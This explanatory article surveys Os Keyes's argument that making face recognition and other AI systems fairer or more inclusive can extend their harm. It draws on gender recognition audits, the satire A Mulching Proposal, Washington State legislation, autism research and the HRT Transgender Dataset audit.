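# Os Keyes on AI ethics, inclusion and existential risk

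## Background and the 2018 study of gender recognition software

Os Keyes is a researcher of data, gender and technology who argues that making a harmful AI system fairer or more inclusive can extend its harm and protect it from criticism. The argument is also relevant to a newer dispute over whether warnings that AI could end humanity distract from the harm it does now. A former data scientist in industry, Keyes began a doctorate in human-centred design at the University of Washington in 2017 and became one of the first recipients of Microsoft Research's Ada Lovelace Fellowship, as Chelsea Yates reported in *Gender, power and tech* (2021), an interview for the university. The online magazine Tech Policy Press lists Keyes as a postdoctoral fellow in political science at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, with a first book, *Trans Science*, under contract with the University of Washington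 Press. Keyes's own website still gave Lowell as their workplace in February 2026.

Keyes's argument starts from a November 2018 paper about software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. By then, AI ethics had a common standard, the FAT framework, under which algorithmic systems should be fair, accountable and transparent. The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency met in February that year. In practice, much of the work had two steps. Researchers ran an algorithmic audit, a structured test of a system for bias, error or other harm, to find which groups it served badly. Engineers could then debias the system by changing its data or model so that errors or outcomes differed less between groups.

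One audit from that first conference shows the approach at its most persuasive. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to other developers. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing set of test faces and 86.2% of another, so the two researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist settled each person's place on a six-point scale of skin type, and the top three points counted as darker. These are the shares of faces that each classifier got wrong:

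| Classifier | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that published only its overall accuracy would have hidden the gap. Photo quality did not explain it. In the South African portraits, which had the most consistent pose and lighting, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

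Buolamwini and Gebru proposed more inclusive test data and accuracy figures for each group as a remedy, an approach Keyes would attack directly in 2019. They defined transparency as publishing the demographic make-up of a dataset, and accountability as reporting performance by group and working to close the gaps. They said accountability should also cover consent and redress, but did not address either. They used the labels "male" and "female" because the companies did, while calling that view of gender reductionist and noting that it fails to address transgender identities. Their audit measured how evenly software classified women and men. They did not examine whether software should classify people by gender at all, which was Keyes's subject.

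### *The Misgendering Machines*

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined automatic gender recognition (AGR), software that assigns a gender to a person from a photograph, video or other bodily data. Keyes told VentureBeat in 2019 that the project began with a paper whose use of facial recognition had made them angry for two years. The first research question was how AGR researchers operationalise gender (turn it into something a program can measure) and what might follow if the technology spread. The second was how researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) treat gender, and AGR's assumptions about it, when they use the software as a tool.

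For the first question, Keyes searched the abstracts in the complete archives of seven leading pattern recognition journals and conferences, ranked by h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite a venue), and found 58 papers from 1995 to 2017. Some developed AGR itself, while others used it only to test a more general face recognition method. Keyes then read each paper for signs of what they call the traditional view of gender, which holds that gender is binary (there are two), immutable (nobody can change theirs) and physiological (the visible body reveals it). That view has no place for transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth, and least of all for non-binary people, who fit neither option. Keyes counted implicit as well as explicit reliance on this view. If a dataset had only the labels "male" and "female", and the researchers did not suggest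 that these might be incomplete, Keyes coded the paper as binary.

| Papers | Binary | Immutable | Physiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on gender (28) | 92.9% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| Gender only a test case (30) | 96.7% | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All (58) | 94.8% | 72.4% | 60.3% |

As counts of papers, the bottom row is 55 for binary, 42 for immutable and 35 for physiological. The binary count is the most certain, because anyone can see that a dataset has only two gender labels. Immutability took more interpretation. One research team, puzzled by a face labelled "female", wrote "we suspect it is a man in a wig!", and Keyes reasonably inferred that the team had not considered that the person might be transgender. Another team listed gender with age and race as "biological traits", from which Keyes inferred that they thought gender was fixed. That inference is weaker, since age changes, though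 not by choice. Keyes is the sole author and mentions no second coder, so the less certain figures rest on one reader's judgement. The physiological share among the general papers is low mostly because they did not define gender, though some researchers inferred gender from lipstick or a moustache instead of bone structure.

For the second question, Keyes found 12 HCI papers, none older than 2014. Most were studies of social networks that ran profile pictures through commercial software. None of the papers mentioned transgender people, described the software's model of gender or listed that model as a limitation. One team compared the software's results with what Twitter users wrote about themselves. Of 2,433 users whose profiles contained a word such as "girl" or "mother", the software classed 82% as female. Of 2,033 users with words such as "husband" or "dude", it classed 86% as male. The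 results therefore contradicted the self-descriptions of about one person in six, in a sample where everyone had used a binary gender word.

Keyes then applied these assumptions to uses that AGR researchers had proposed. Some had suggested cameras that would alert an operator when a person of the "wrong" gender entered a bathroom. The operator might ask for identity papers, on which gender is hard to change in many places, or call the police. Keyes documents police violence against transgender people, especially transgender women of colour. Another proposal was a billboard that shows cars to men and dresses to women. This would do less harm, but a transgender man who saw it switch to dresses as he approached would know that the software had classed him as a woman. AGR could also affect the design of buildings, because an architect who installs it at bathroom doors has a reason to leave out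 any bathroom that does not fit its two categories.

Keyes mainly recommended that designers not build or deploy AGR. Designers can instead ask whether a product or a room needs a gender at all, or directly measure what they were using gender as a proxy for, as advertisers do when they target interests instead of demographics. Researchers who need to know people's gender can ask them or rely on what they have disclosed, and should define the term in each paper. Keyes also wanted HCI's professional body to run courses and produce guidelines on gender. Finally, Keyes called for a full audit of the leading AGR models on racially diverse images of transgender people, to find out how inaccurate the software was in practice.

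### Why more faces and more categories would not repair it

*Gender Shades* suggests the obvious reply that software which fails on people missing from its data can be fixed by adding them. Keyes answers that some error may be unavoidable, but errors that fall mostly on one population are discrimination, and transgender people already face such errors nearly everywhere. Researchers had also tried adding transgender faces to the data and, Keyes grants, had strictly speaking succeeded. But their software still assumed a strong link between body and gender, and it still sorted people into a fixed list of genders. It is hard to see how such a list could include every non-binary gender.

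Keyes's last objection would apply even if AGR were accurate. Whatever cue it uses, AGR assigns a gender from outside, whereas a transgender person's life is evidence that self-knowledge comes first. Keyes concludes that an inclusive system for defining people's gender without their consent is "a contradiction in terms".

Adding a non-binary category to a list of genders has caused problems in practice. Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira (2024), in *From language to algorithm*, describe a team that added a non-binary class to its classifier and trained it on photographs of celebrities. Only 36% of those celebrities called themselves non-binary; the others used words such as "genderqueer" or "agender", so in the reviewers' view the class misgendered most of the people in it. That view is a little strict, since "non-binary" is often an umbrella term. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image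 Generative Models* (2025) reports a different problem. Its researchers used one AI model to label the people in pictures generated by other models. When they added "nonbinary" to the options, the labelling model chose it for 332 of 5,675,715 figures.

In March 2019, some ticket machines in Berlin used automatic gender recognition (AGR) to give women a cheaper fare, a promotion that VentureBeat tied to International Women's Day. Keyes called it "an exclusionary stunt that legitimizes the technology". If the operator had trained the software on thousands of transgender women, it would have refused the discount to fewer of them. But the machines would still have determined who counted as a woman, and a misclassified passenger could have offered only her own word, which they could not take into account. In saying that the promotion "legitimizes the technology", Keyes predicted that friendly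 uses would make AGR familiar and convenient, and so reduce resistance to damaging ones. Keyes offered no evidence that this happened in Berlin, but the charge of exclusion does not depend on it.

If gender is what people know themselves to be, a photograph cannot show it, but a critic can reject that premise. Someone who thinks gender lies partly in how others see a person, or who only wants a statistical guess at how people would describe themselves, will find AGR more or less accurate rather than incoherent. They still need to explain why anyone should guess when it is possible to ask.

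Two replies accept much of Keyes's diagnosis but consider different remedies. Pennisi's *Operationalization of (Trans)gender in Facial Recognition Systems* (2024) explores how research on stereotyping could guide the collection of more inclusive images, but concedes that many experts would think the gain too small to justify the effort. In *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), Quaresmini and Zanotti note that companies deploy AGR whatever ethicists think of it, and they doubt that a complete ban is feasible. Their system shows a person its guess and allows five seconds to correct it, and the correction is final. They would also bar AGR from any setting where the result decides who gets a service or an advantage. This rules out a vending machine that gives women a discount on bus tickets, and they agree with Keyes about the Berlin case. Few uses remain, but they would still allow an online clothes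 shop to use AGR to choose whether to open on the men's or the women's section.

### From papers to products

A content analysis of research papers can show what researchers assumed, but not how often commercial products make mistakes, because companies may train their software on other data or for other purposes, and Keyes noted in 2018 that many commercial applications were little more than prototypes. Keyes inferred from how researchers designed AGR that it would probably misclassify transgender people.

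A year later, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested commercial services on 2,450 Instagram photographs whose owners had stated their gender in a hashtag. On average, the services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft correctly classified 98.3% of women, 97.6% of men, 87.3% of transgender women and 70.5% of transgender men, according to the figures that Quaresmini and Zanotti reproduce. None of the services could return a non-binary gender.

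Keyes was therefore right about the direction, and the software misclassified every non-binary person. Its accuracy for transgender men and women varied widely by product. IBM's classifier was correct for 94.3% of the transgender women, while Amazon's was correct for only 61.7% of the transgender men. The researchers wanted companies to stop classifying gender and use labels such as "long hair" instead, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019). A vendor could, however, read the same results as a reason to make its gender classifier more accurate.

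It is harder to establish whether the research field has changed since 2018. Thieme and colleagues read 50 papers on face and gender recognition, with two coders for each, and found that 43 left out transgender and non-binary people. This was despite including "trans" and "non-binary" among their search terms, which should have favoured papers that mention such people. The other seven papers mostly treated being transgender as a course of hormones or surgery, and some raised concerns about people using it to deceive a security system. But the papers date from 2010 to 2020, and most of that decade had passed before Keyes published. There is later evidence from a neighbouring field. In *Beyond the binary*, Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) reviewed 107 papers from a speech technology conference between 2013 and 2023 and found a binary definition of gender in 86% of them, with the first signs of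 improvement in 2023.

A few papers suggest that researchers' awareness of the limits of binary gender labels has moved faster than their data. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) uses a binary classifier to study bias, though its researchers write that they "do not condone the use of automated gender recognition in practice". *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (2025) accepts that gender is fluid but uses two labels, on the ground that all existing datasets have only those. Quaresmini and Zanotti also lacked non-binary images, because other researchers who have collected them keep them private. They trained their own system on pictures labelled "male" and "female", and its initial accuracy for non-binary people is zero.

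## 2019: why Keyes thinks inclusion can make a harmful system worse

In 2019 Keyes argued that adding more photographs of transgender and non-binary people to face datasets, with better labels, could do harm, even though it would answer many of the complaints about those datasets. By then their criticism extended beyond gender recognition to the idea that a system becomes ethical once it works equally well for the groups it served badly. That idea can be called "fairness as inclusion", though Keyes did not use the term.

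Keyes set out the case in *Counting the Countless*, an essay in the online magazine Real Life. The essay grew out of a request from the Seattle Non-Binary Collective for a talk on how transgender and non-binary people could get involved in data science. Keyes replied that data science was "a profound threat to queer existences", and the group stopped answering. Keyes explained the reply in a talk at Seattle University and then in the essay. The essay was out by 21 April 2019, when Data Smart Schools published *Thinking against data science*, a summary that applies it to education.

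### From administrative violence to data violence

Keyes starts from the premise that there is no fixed test for being transgender. It depends on context and on people's freedom to decide for themselves, whereas official records require fixed answers. Keyes borrows the term "administrative violence" from Dean Spade, who writes on transgender issues and the law, to describe how administrative systems "create narrow categories of gender and force people into them" before those people can meet their basic needs.

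Someone who wants to change the name and gender on a mobile phone account has to show the company a matching identity document. The government requires a doctor's letter to issue that document, and the doctor requires particular symptoms to write the letter. After the applicant has met all three requirements, the bank account is still in the old name. The applicant has also had to accept a choice of two genders and a medical definition of being transgender, and several organisations now have a record that the applicant is transgender.

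According to Keyes, Spade thinks reform cannot fix this because the state exists to keep people in categories. A third gender option on identity documents would help people who can afford a new document and can risk the state's attention, but it would also confirm that the state decides what gender someone is. The phone example supports a narrower conclusion. A government that stopped requiring the doctor's letter would have less power over the applicant, so some reforms do reduce a system's power.

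Keyes sees data science as an extension of the same logic. They define it as the quantitative analysis of large amounts of data to make decisions, and they object to each part. Quantitative analysis needs categories. Suppose a survey lets people describe their gender in a free-text box. Before analysts can count the answers, they must decide whether "bigender" and "nonbinary" belong together, and whether transgender women go with other women or in a separate group. The results contain only the analysts' categories, whatever respondents wrote. The demand for large amounts of data encourages organisations to record as many people as possible, for as long as possible, in a standard form. Automating decisions removes the "human factor", and Keyes says that removing it makes a system inhumane by definition.

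That last step is a play on words, because the officials and doctors in the phone example were human and still treated the applicant badly. The survey example is better, because the loss is real and no analyst can avoid it. But Keyes's own case depends on counting. Their 2018 study counted papers, and Scheuerman and colleagues could measure errors on transgender people only by putting people into groups.

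Anna Lauren Hoffmann's term "data violence" extends Spade's idea to harm done through data systems and the categories they impose. Both companies and states can cause this harm, and companies see far more of a person's life than a licensing office does. Someone who has changed their name with a phone company, a bank and a government has left a record with each. If a background-check website publishes the old records, anyone who searches for the phone number learns that its owner is transgender.

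### The sensor in the corner shop

Keyes's best example concerns health insurance rather than gender. They write that some insurers track what food customers buy and charge less to those who eat well. Keyes did their shopping at a corner shop in Seattle and ate fried chicken about once a month. If the restaurant reports its sales to the insurer and the shop does not, the insurer sees only the fried chicken and raises the premium. Such gaps are most likely to hurt poor people, immigrants and people of colour. Keyes predicts that an insurer who heard this criticism would agree with it and put a sensor in the corner shop too. The scheme would then be fairer, but the insurer would also know more about its poorest customers. Keyes responds that the remedy for ubiquitous tracking is not "track me better". Data Smart Schools describes a hypothetical transgender pupil with patchy attendance and medical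 records, whose school would likewise respond to the gaps by collecting more data.

The insurer's answer is imaginary, but there are real examples in face recognition. In January 2019 IBM released a set of one million annotated faces. Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data on Individual Face Identification*, call the release a direct response to audits that had found racial and gender bias. IBM had taken the photographs from Flickr, under licences that allowed reuse, without notifying the people who posted them. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, describe a startup that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect images of millions of citizens' faces from street cameras, transport security and a national database.

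Keyes goes too far in saying that data science responds to criticism only by watching people more. An insurer could abandon the scheme or stop counting missing purchases against customers, and some companies later withdrew products that analyze faces. But demands for diverse data give companies a respectable reason to collect more, sometimes from people who have little chance to refuse.

### Two objections to more diverse faces

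Keyes then discusses the *Gender Shades* audit, naming Buolamwini but not Gebru. Keyes says that Buolamwini's recommendation, developed in a later paper that Keyes does not name, was to train on more diverse faces, and calls this "a fundamentally reformist approach". A reformist change improves how a system works while leaving its purpose and power intact.

One of Keyes's objections, also made in *The Misgendering Machines*, is that more diverse data cannot help transgender people because the purpose of gender recognition is to impose a narrow view of gender. Keyes acknowledges that Buolamwini noted this narrow view in 2018, but complains that the later paper did not mention it.

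Keyes's other objection is that more diverse data may not help Black people, the group it is meant to serve. Keyes takes this argument from the writer Zoé Samudzi's Daily Beast essay, *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*. Police are the main customers for face recognition, and they already stop and arrest Black people disproportionately. Software that recognises more Black faces would give police a better tool to use against them. Hassein's *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) took a similar position. Keyes concludes that reform makes violent systems "more efficiently violent, under the guise of ethics and inclusion".

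The argument has a gap here. Buolamwini and Gebru had tested software that labels a face as male or female, whereas Samudzi objects to software that identifies people. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a diverse set of faces can help to train either kind, and police can use labels as well as names. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) cites a report that IBM used New York police footage to build a tool for searching video by skin tone and hair colour.

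Keyes closes the essay by calling for a "radical data science" in which people would control their own data, the data would keep its context and allow for many ways of living, and nobody would suffer for staying out. Keyes admits to still working out how to get there. They do not tell transgender people to avoid working in data science, since people need to eat, but they refuse to train data scientists. They advise readers to refuse to take part in such systems where possible and to build alternatives. Refusal can be expensive, as in the insurance example, where Keyes's premium rose because data about them were missing. Individual refusal is therefore a weak remedy until someone can stop organisations from penalising it. MediaWell's *Please do not include us* (2019) advertises a September workshop on a similar question, the harms of inclusion in AI development and who bears them.

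### *A Mulching Proposal*

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) uses satire to argue that inclusion can make a harmful system worse. Its title recalls Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, which in 1729 recommended that the Irish poor sell their children as food. The paper is written as a conference paper by researchers helping an imaginary company, Logan-Nolan Industries, to meet the FAT framework. The company turns old people into hash browns and a butter substitute. It first used volunteers, but ran short of them. Now an algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, software estimates from photographs which of them are over 60, and drones collect those people.

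The researchers test the algorithm for fairness on 900 photographs of employees and their relatives, who have "consented" through their employment contracts. It picks 44.6% of white cisgender men (men who are not transgender) but as few as 0.7% of one other group. The researchers find this bias against white men unacceptable, so the engineers add photographs and social data from 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour, and the rates even out.

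For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object. Anyone who objects speaks to a human operator, who can confirm or reverse the decision. Afterwards, the company sends the family the serial numbers of any food that contains their relative, and the family has 30 days to appeal. If they win, the company offers them another old person of equal or greater "wholesomeness", at a discount.

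For transparency, the drone lists every variable the algorithm used, including Facebook friends and Christmas cards, with the person's score on each. Warning signs go up in public and private places. A website lets people upload their photographs and try the model, and the company gives up its right to sue outside researchers who examine its software. Several of these measures also benefit the company. Letters to people who narrowly escaped selection are free advertising, and the website brings in more data, much as the sensor would for the insurer.

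The two tables of results give selection rates for 30 groups, formed from six racial categories and five gender categories. Averaged over the racial categories, they come to this:

| Group | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cisgender men | 22.8% | 51.1% |
| Cisgender women | 16.6% | 49.5% |
| Transgender men | 2.3% | 49.5% |
| Transgender women | 1.6% | 49.3% |
| Non-binary people | 1.7% | 48.7% |
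| All 30 groups | 9.0% | 49.6% |

The rates range from 0.7% to 44.6% before the audit and from 41.2% to 56.9% after it, so the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 43.9 percentage points to 15.7. The rate for white cisgender men stays at 44.6%, while the rates for the other 29 groups all rise. If all the groups are the same size, the fairer system kills more than five times as many people as the original. The increase would be smaller in a mostly white population, because the rates for white cisgender men and women change least.

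Keyes and colleagues invented these data and apparently made little effort to hide it. For cisgender men, every rate after the audit has the same last two digits as the rate before it, so that 16.9% becomes 56.9%. The fivefold rise is therefore an illustration, not a measured effect of debiasing. Equality didn't require the rise either, because any shared rate, including zero, would satisfy a test that compares selection rates between groups. The engineers could have narrowed the gap by taking fewer white men. The researchers in the satire also promise to check whether false positives and false negatives fall evenly, but they report only how many people the algorithm selected, so the tables don't show whether it became better at finding people who were old and lonely.

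### What the satire proves

In the satire's discussion section, the fictional researchers concede that some readers may think murdering old people is wrong in principle, however well the algorithm works, and may accuse them of lending the company scientific approval. They also quote a 2018 paper on data science and politics in which Ben Green asks whether a given change is a "reformist or non-reformist reform". They reply that they are simply researchers, and that if their approach is inadequate then FAT must be inadequate too.

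The counterexample works because anyone who thinks that a fair, accountable and transparent system is therefore ethical must either accept the mulching machine or give up the claim. A defender of the framework can answer that Logan-Nolan met its principles only in name, because giving people ten seconds to appeal to the company that plans to turn them into food is not accountability. That is a good answer, but it concedes much of Keyes's argument. If accountability means that people can refuse a system altogether, an auditor cannot establish it by comparing error rates and has to ask whether the system should exist.

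One counterexample cannot show that fairness work is useless or usually harmful. Nobody would defend Logan-Nolan's purpose, so extending its system to more people only adds to the harm. The systems that researchers actually audit mostly have disputed or mixed purposes, and for those it matters whether the harm comes from errors or from correct results. If a share *e* of a system's uses end in error, an error does harm *E*, and a correct result does harm *C* (negative if the result helps), then the average harm per use is *eE* + (1 − *e*)*C*. Cutting errors lowers this average only if *E* is greater than *C*. Total harm also depends on how often people use the system, and they may use it more as it improves.

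In the mulching case, a correct result kills someone whom an oversight would have spared, so greater accuracy makes things worse. By contrast, Buolamwini cites transgender drivers whose accounts Uber reportedly deactivated after its face check failed. Inclusion would have helped them, at least while Uber required the check, because a correct result would have let them work.

Police face recognition is a harder case because it can make two kinds of mistake, missing someone who is in the database or matching an innocent person to someone else's photograph. Samudzi's objection concerns missed matches, which protect people from police attention. Dulhanty and Wong offer some evidence that inclusion in training data removes this protection. They tested ArcFace, an open-source face recognition system, on photographs of 1,000 people who were in its training data and 1,000 who were not, searching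 for each person among more than a million other faces. ArcFace ranked the right person first 79.71% of the time for people in the training data and 75.73% for the others. The gap was 6.8 points for women and 1.2 for men. The two sets contained different people, so something besides inclusion may explain part of the difference. The experiment also did not test what happens when developers add more people from one racial group.

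False matches do the opposite kind of harm. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, lists three people police arrested between 2019 and 2023 after face recognition misidentified them. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police accused her of carjacking and robbery. Michael Oliver lost his job. Police arrested Robert Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. Software that made fewer false matches of Black faces would have made such arrests less likely.

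Samudzi had considered this argument and called it well-meaning. She answered in The Daily Beast that American police and prisons do not mainly aim to arrest the right people, so a more accurate tool would not make them just. That may be true, but Williams needed the software to be right or the police not to use it. Much of the dispute is about whether to compare an accurate system with an inaccurate one or with none. It may well be better than the first and worse than the second, and which comparison matters depends on whether a ban is possible.

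### Whether Buolamwini and Gebru were reformists

Keyes had some grounds for the label. *Gender Shades* did recommend more inclusive data, and companies responded by improving their products. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies released new versions within seven months, and that errors on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. If gender recognition is harmful however well it works, the audit made a harmful product easier to sell.

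But neither woman thought accuracy was enough, and both said so publicly by the time of Keyes's essay or soon after. In late 2018 Buolamwini launched the Safe Face Pledge, which asked companies to rule out lethal uses of face analysis and to monitor it for bias. The pledge's publicity also included a complaint that training sets lacked diversity, so she was pursuing both better data and limits on use. In March 2019, 78 scientists signed a letter calling on Amazon to stop selling its face recognition software to police. Gebru writes in *Race and Gender* that she and Margaret Mitchell wrote the first draft.

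Buolamwini's testimony to Congress on 22 May 2019 comes close to Keyes's position and cites Keyes in three footnotes. She warned that authoritarian governments, advertisers and personal enemies could abuse face tools "regardless of accuracy", and that more inclusive data might not remove the disparities. She asked for a moratorium on police use. By Keyes's standard even this request is partly reformist, because the moratorium would last only until Congress adopted suitable regulations, and she wanted vendors to report their performance on national benchmarks. Her organisation's page on *Facial Recognition Technology* quotes the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who says the technology is harmful when inaccurate and "incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets".

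Gebru went further in the same 2019 book chapter, arguing that gender recognition can reinforce stereotypes however accurate it is. She also complained that few people in the field ask whether some technologies should exist at all. She still thought accuracy mattered, and described a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested because Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" as a threat. A better translation would have prevented the arrest, but so would having an officer read the original Arabic.

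The two women then joined Raji and three others in writing *Saving Face*, which criticises audits themselves. Several proposed American laws would have made approval of face recognition depend on audit results, the kind of legitimising effect that Keyes feared. Raji and colleagues opposed this. They tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Microsoft and Amazon had apparently fixed little beyond the gender classification that earlier public audits had measured. Their gaps between the best- and worst-served groups were at most half a percentage point on gender but about 29 points on age. Clarifai, which those audits had not covered, had a gap of 19.1 points on gender.

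The paper cites both Keyes and Hoffmann. It says that gender classification does harm even when it is correct, and that auditors must not "normalize tasks that are inherently harmful to certain communities". On this view, an audit can give a reason to stop a product, but a good result is never enough to justify the product.

"Reformist" thus fairly describes one recommendation in *Gender Shades*, but not the people who made it. They still disagreed with Keyes's 2019 position on whether improving a system can be worthwhile while campaigners try to restrict it. They had less reason to disagree about audits, since Keyes had also called for one in 2018.

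## 2019 to 2022: fairness campaigns, audits and the case for bans

Keyes thinks a campaign for fairer face recognition can do harm even if no engineer changes the software, because harm can be discursive as well as material. They explained the distinction on the podcast The Good Robot, in an interview that Mackereth published as *Os Keyes on Avoiding Universalism and 'Silver Bullets' in Tech Design*. Material harm is direct, as when police jail someone because of a face match or a family loses its home after software flags a benefits claim as fraud. Discursive harm comes from a change in how people understand and discuss a problem, or a group of people, which limits what they think anyone can do about it.

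Keyes finds four discursive harms in campaigns for fairer face recognition. Such campaigns present the problem as a technical one that engineers can solve by evening out error rates. They sustain the belief that a face reveals who someone is. They don't challenge the idea of putting a high-definition camera on every pole. They also present the technology industry as rescuing people its own products have harmed, which lets a company collect more surveillance data and call this anti-racist.

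Some of these charges are stronger than others. The belief about what faces reveal matters for software that guesses gender or emotion, but software can match a face to a passport photograph without relying on any such belief. Saying nothing about cameras is an omission, and a campaigner can oppose both bias and cameras, as Buolamwini did. The charge about technical framing is easier to check, because legislators write down their reasons.

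### How a ban in Washington State became a rule about evidence

Washington State's House Bill 1654, introduced in January 2019, would have barred state and local government from using face recognition until certain conditions were met, according to the staff analysis in the House of Representatives' *HB 1654* (2019). Keyes testified for it on 6 February, alongside the American Civil Liberties Union and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. The committee report summarises the supporters' case without attributing individual points. Supporters said the bill would allow government use only when someone could prove the technology unbiased, a fairness condition of the kind Keyes attacks. But they also said that even an unbiased system would make people less willing to speak or move freely in public. The state's sheriffs and police chiefs replied that officers treat a match as a lead, much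 like an anonymous tip.

On 22 February a committee replaced the general prohibition with notice and consent rules, a ban on monitoring public spaces without probable cause, and a ban on analysing footage from police body cameras. Six days later another committee cut almost everything from the bill. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1654* (2019), a match could not be the "sole basis" for probable cause. Even that version died in committee, according to LegiScan's *WA HB1654* (2019).

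The final text supports Keyes's first charge. The reason it gives is that face recognition is less accurate for women, young people and people of colour, and its only rule is a precaution against false matches, so it has no rule for a system that tracks people accurately. However, the police had opposed the stronger bill, and legislators might have weakened it whatever its supporters had said.

In 2020 Washington State passed a law on face recognition, Senate Bill 6280, which Microsoft's president welcomed. The bill required public notice, training for operators, annual reports and independent tests of accuracy across groups, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *Bill establishing facial recognition regulations receives a hearing* (2020). These requirements are close to the FAT framework, though the law also generally requires a warrant for ongoing surveillance. Talk of bias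 can also end in stronger rules. San Francisco banned city agencies from using face recognition in May 2019 and gave racial injustice as one of its reasons.

### Who is in a position to object

A company can be accountable only to people whose complaints it takes seriously, and Keyes's work on disability concerns people who designers may not think can complain at all. Bennett and Keyes had already argued in *What Is the Point of Fairness?* (2019) that AI ethics for disabled people should aim at justice instead of fairness. They use "justice" to include repairing past harm and sometimes withholding a system.

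In *Automating autism*, Keyes (2020) examined 82 papers on using machine learning to diagnose autism from evidence such as eye movements, gait or recordings of speech. Keyes found the papers by searching for work on autism and machine learning and then following citations. Keyes also examined two years of press coverage and marketing for Daivergent, a company that pays autistic people $15 to $20 an hour to label data for AI. Keyes, who writes as an autistic person, used critical discourse analysis, a method of reading for the assumptions behind descriptions of a group and for whose voices are missing.

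Keyes concludes that both sets of texts portray autistic people as unable to understand other people or themselves, and therefore lacking agency. One research team called the parents "participants", although the data came from their children, some as old as 17. Another designed a screening app for parents, carers and health professionals, but not for people who wanted to assess themselves. With one exception, no autistic person spoke in the Daivergent material. The company's founders and the press praised autistic workers for their loyalty and for doing repetitive work "month after month".

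An autistic person who disputes a diagnosis must persuade people who have described autism as a lack of self-knowledge. AI ethics principles such as transparency and accountability are of little use here, because both depend on developers treating the person as a credible witness. In the podcast interview, Keyes compared the position to quicksand, where a person's own weight helps to hold them down. An audit of error rates would miss this harm, even if the software diagnosed every group equally well.

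Keyes's evidence about the papers is weaker than the argument about ethics. The 2018 study of gender recognition counted assumptions, but this one doesn't, so it doesn't show how many of the 82 papers describe autistic people in this way. Researchers who study children also need the parents' consent. One of the most striking quotations, in which a Salesforce manager distinguishes "these folks" from "people", comes from an article about disabled workers in general, not from Daivergent. Keyes links such language to the abuse of autistic people in treatment, but says that AI research reinforces it only "in a small way". Keyes has some support from a neighbouring field, where Nagy (2022), in *Autism and the Making of Emotion AI*, found that developers of emotion recognition had repeatedly used autism as an appealing application and a testing ground.

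### What an audit needs in order to work

In their 2022 paper *Feeling fixes*, Keyes and Austin conducted their own audit of the HRT Transgender Dataset, a collection of more than a million images of 38 transgender people. A team led by Karl Ricanek at the University of North Carolina Wilmington had taken the images from YouTube videos in which people recorded the effects of hormone replacement therapy (HRT). The team wanted face recognition to keep track of people as hormones changed their faces, and Ricanek had raised the possibility that terrorists would take hormones to cross the American border.

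Keyes and Austin obtained about 90 emails under the state's public records law, looked up archived web pages and traced who had received the data. Both are transgender, and both kept journals of how the work affected them. They compared the records with what the team had told journalists and people in the videos:

| The team's account | What Keyes and Austin found |
|---|---|
| The videos had Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse | None of the videos they could identify had one |
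| The team contacted the people who made the videos | No record of this, and a 2015 email that implied nobody had consented |
| The team shared only links to the videos | A shared folder held the complete video files |
| Distribution stopped in 2014 | Researchers received access as late as 2017, and the folder was still open without a password in April 2021 |

The records contained 16 requests for the data, all granted, from 15 institutions in seven countries. Some recipients had apparently passed the data on. None of those who replied to Keyes and Austin had heard from Ricanek that he had withdrawn it. The university's ethics board had no record of the project, and Ricanek did not answer Keyes and Austin's questions.

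Keyes and Austin conclude that audits as currently conceived are "toothless" but not pointless. An audit confined to one organisation cannot follow data through seven countries, so everyone who reuses or passes on data should be required to keep records and answer auditors. Anger kept Keyes and Austin going, but they doubt that they could have hidden it and carried on working beside Ricanek's team, as a company's own auditor might have to. Designers of audits want marginalised people to take part because they recognise harms that others miss, but marginalised employees are also the most likely to find the work painful and to suffer for saying so.

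They would rather "un-invent" harmful algorithms than fix them, which would mean changing organisations until nobody there would think of building one. They suggest that the discomfort an audit causes developers could help, because it exposes assumptions the developers did not know they had.

This was one notorious university dataset, examined from outside, so the claims about audits inside companies are partly conjecture. But the case also shows that an audit can uncover facts, since two outsiders with a records request discovered that the videos were still available years after their supposed withdrawal. Geiger and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about their own cases, in which audits failed to settle a dispute but allowed wider arguments about whether and how institutions should use algorithms.

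### Small systems and outright bans

Keyes proposes building technology for smaller groups of people. They told Yates in 2021 that a developer can realistically collect representative data from a community of 500 people, but not from 5 billion, and that the 500 can complain much more easily when something goes wrong. On The Good Robot they said that nobody needs to build something for a billion users, and that people probably shouldn't. They want communities to design and maintain more of their own technology, using methods that match its aims, and they argue that a product made by exploited workers cannot be feminist. They decline to define good technology in general and accept that separate communities sometimes need common standards.

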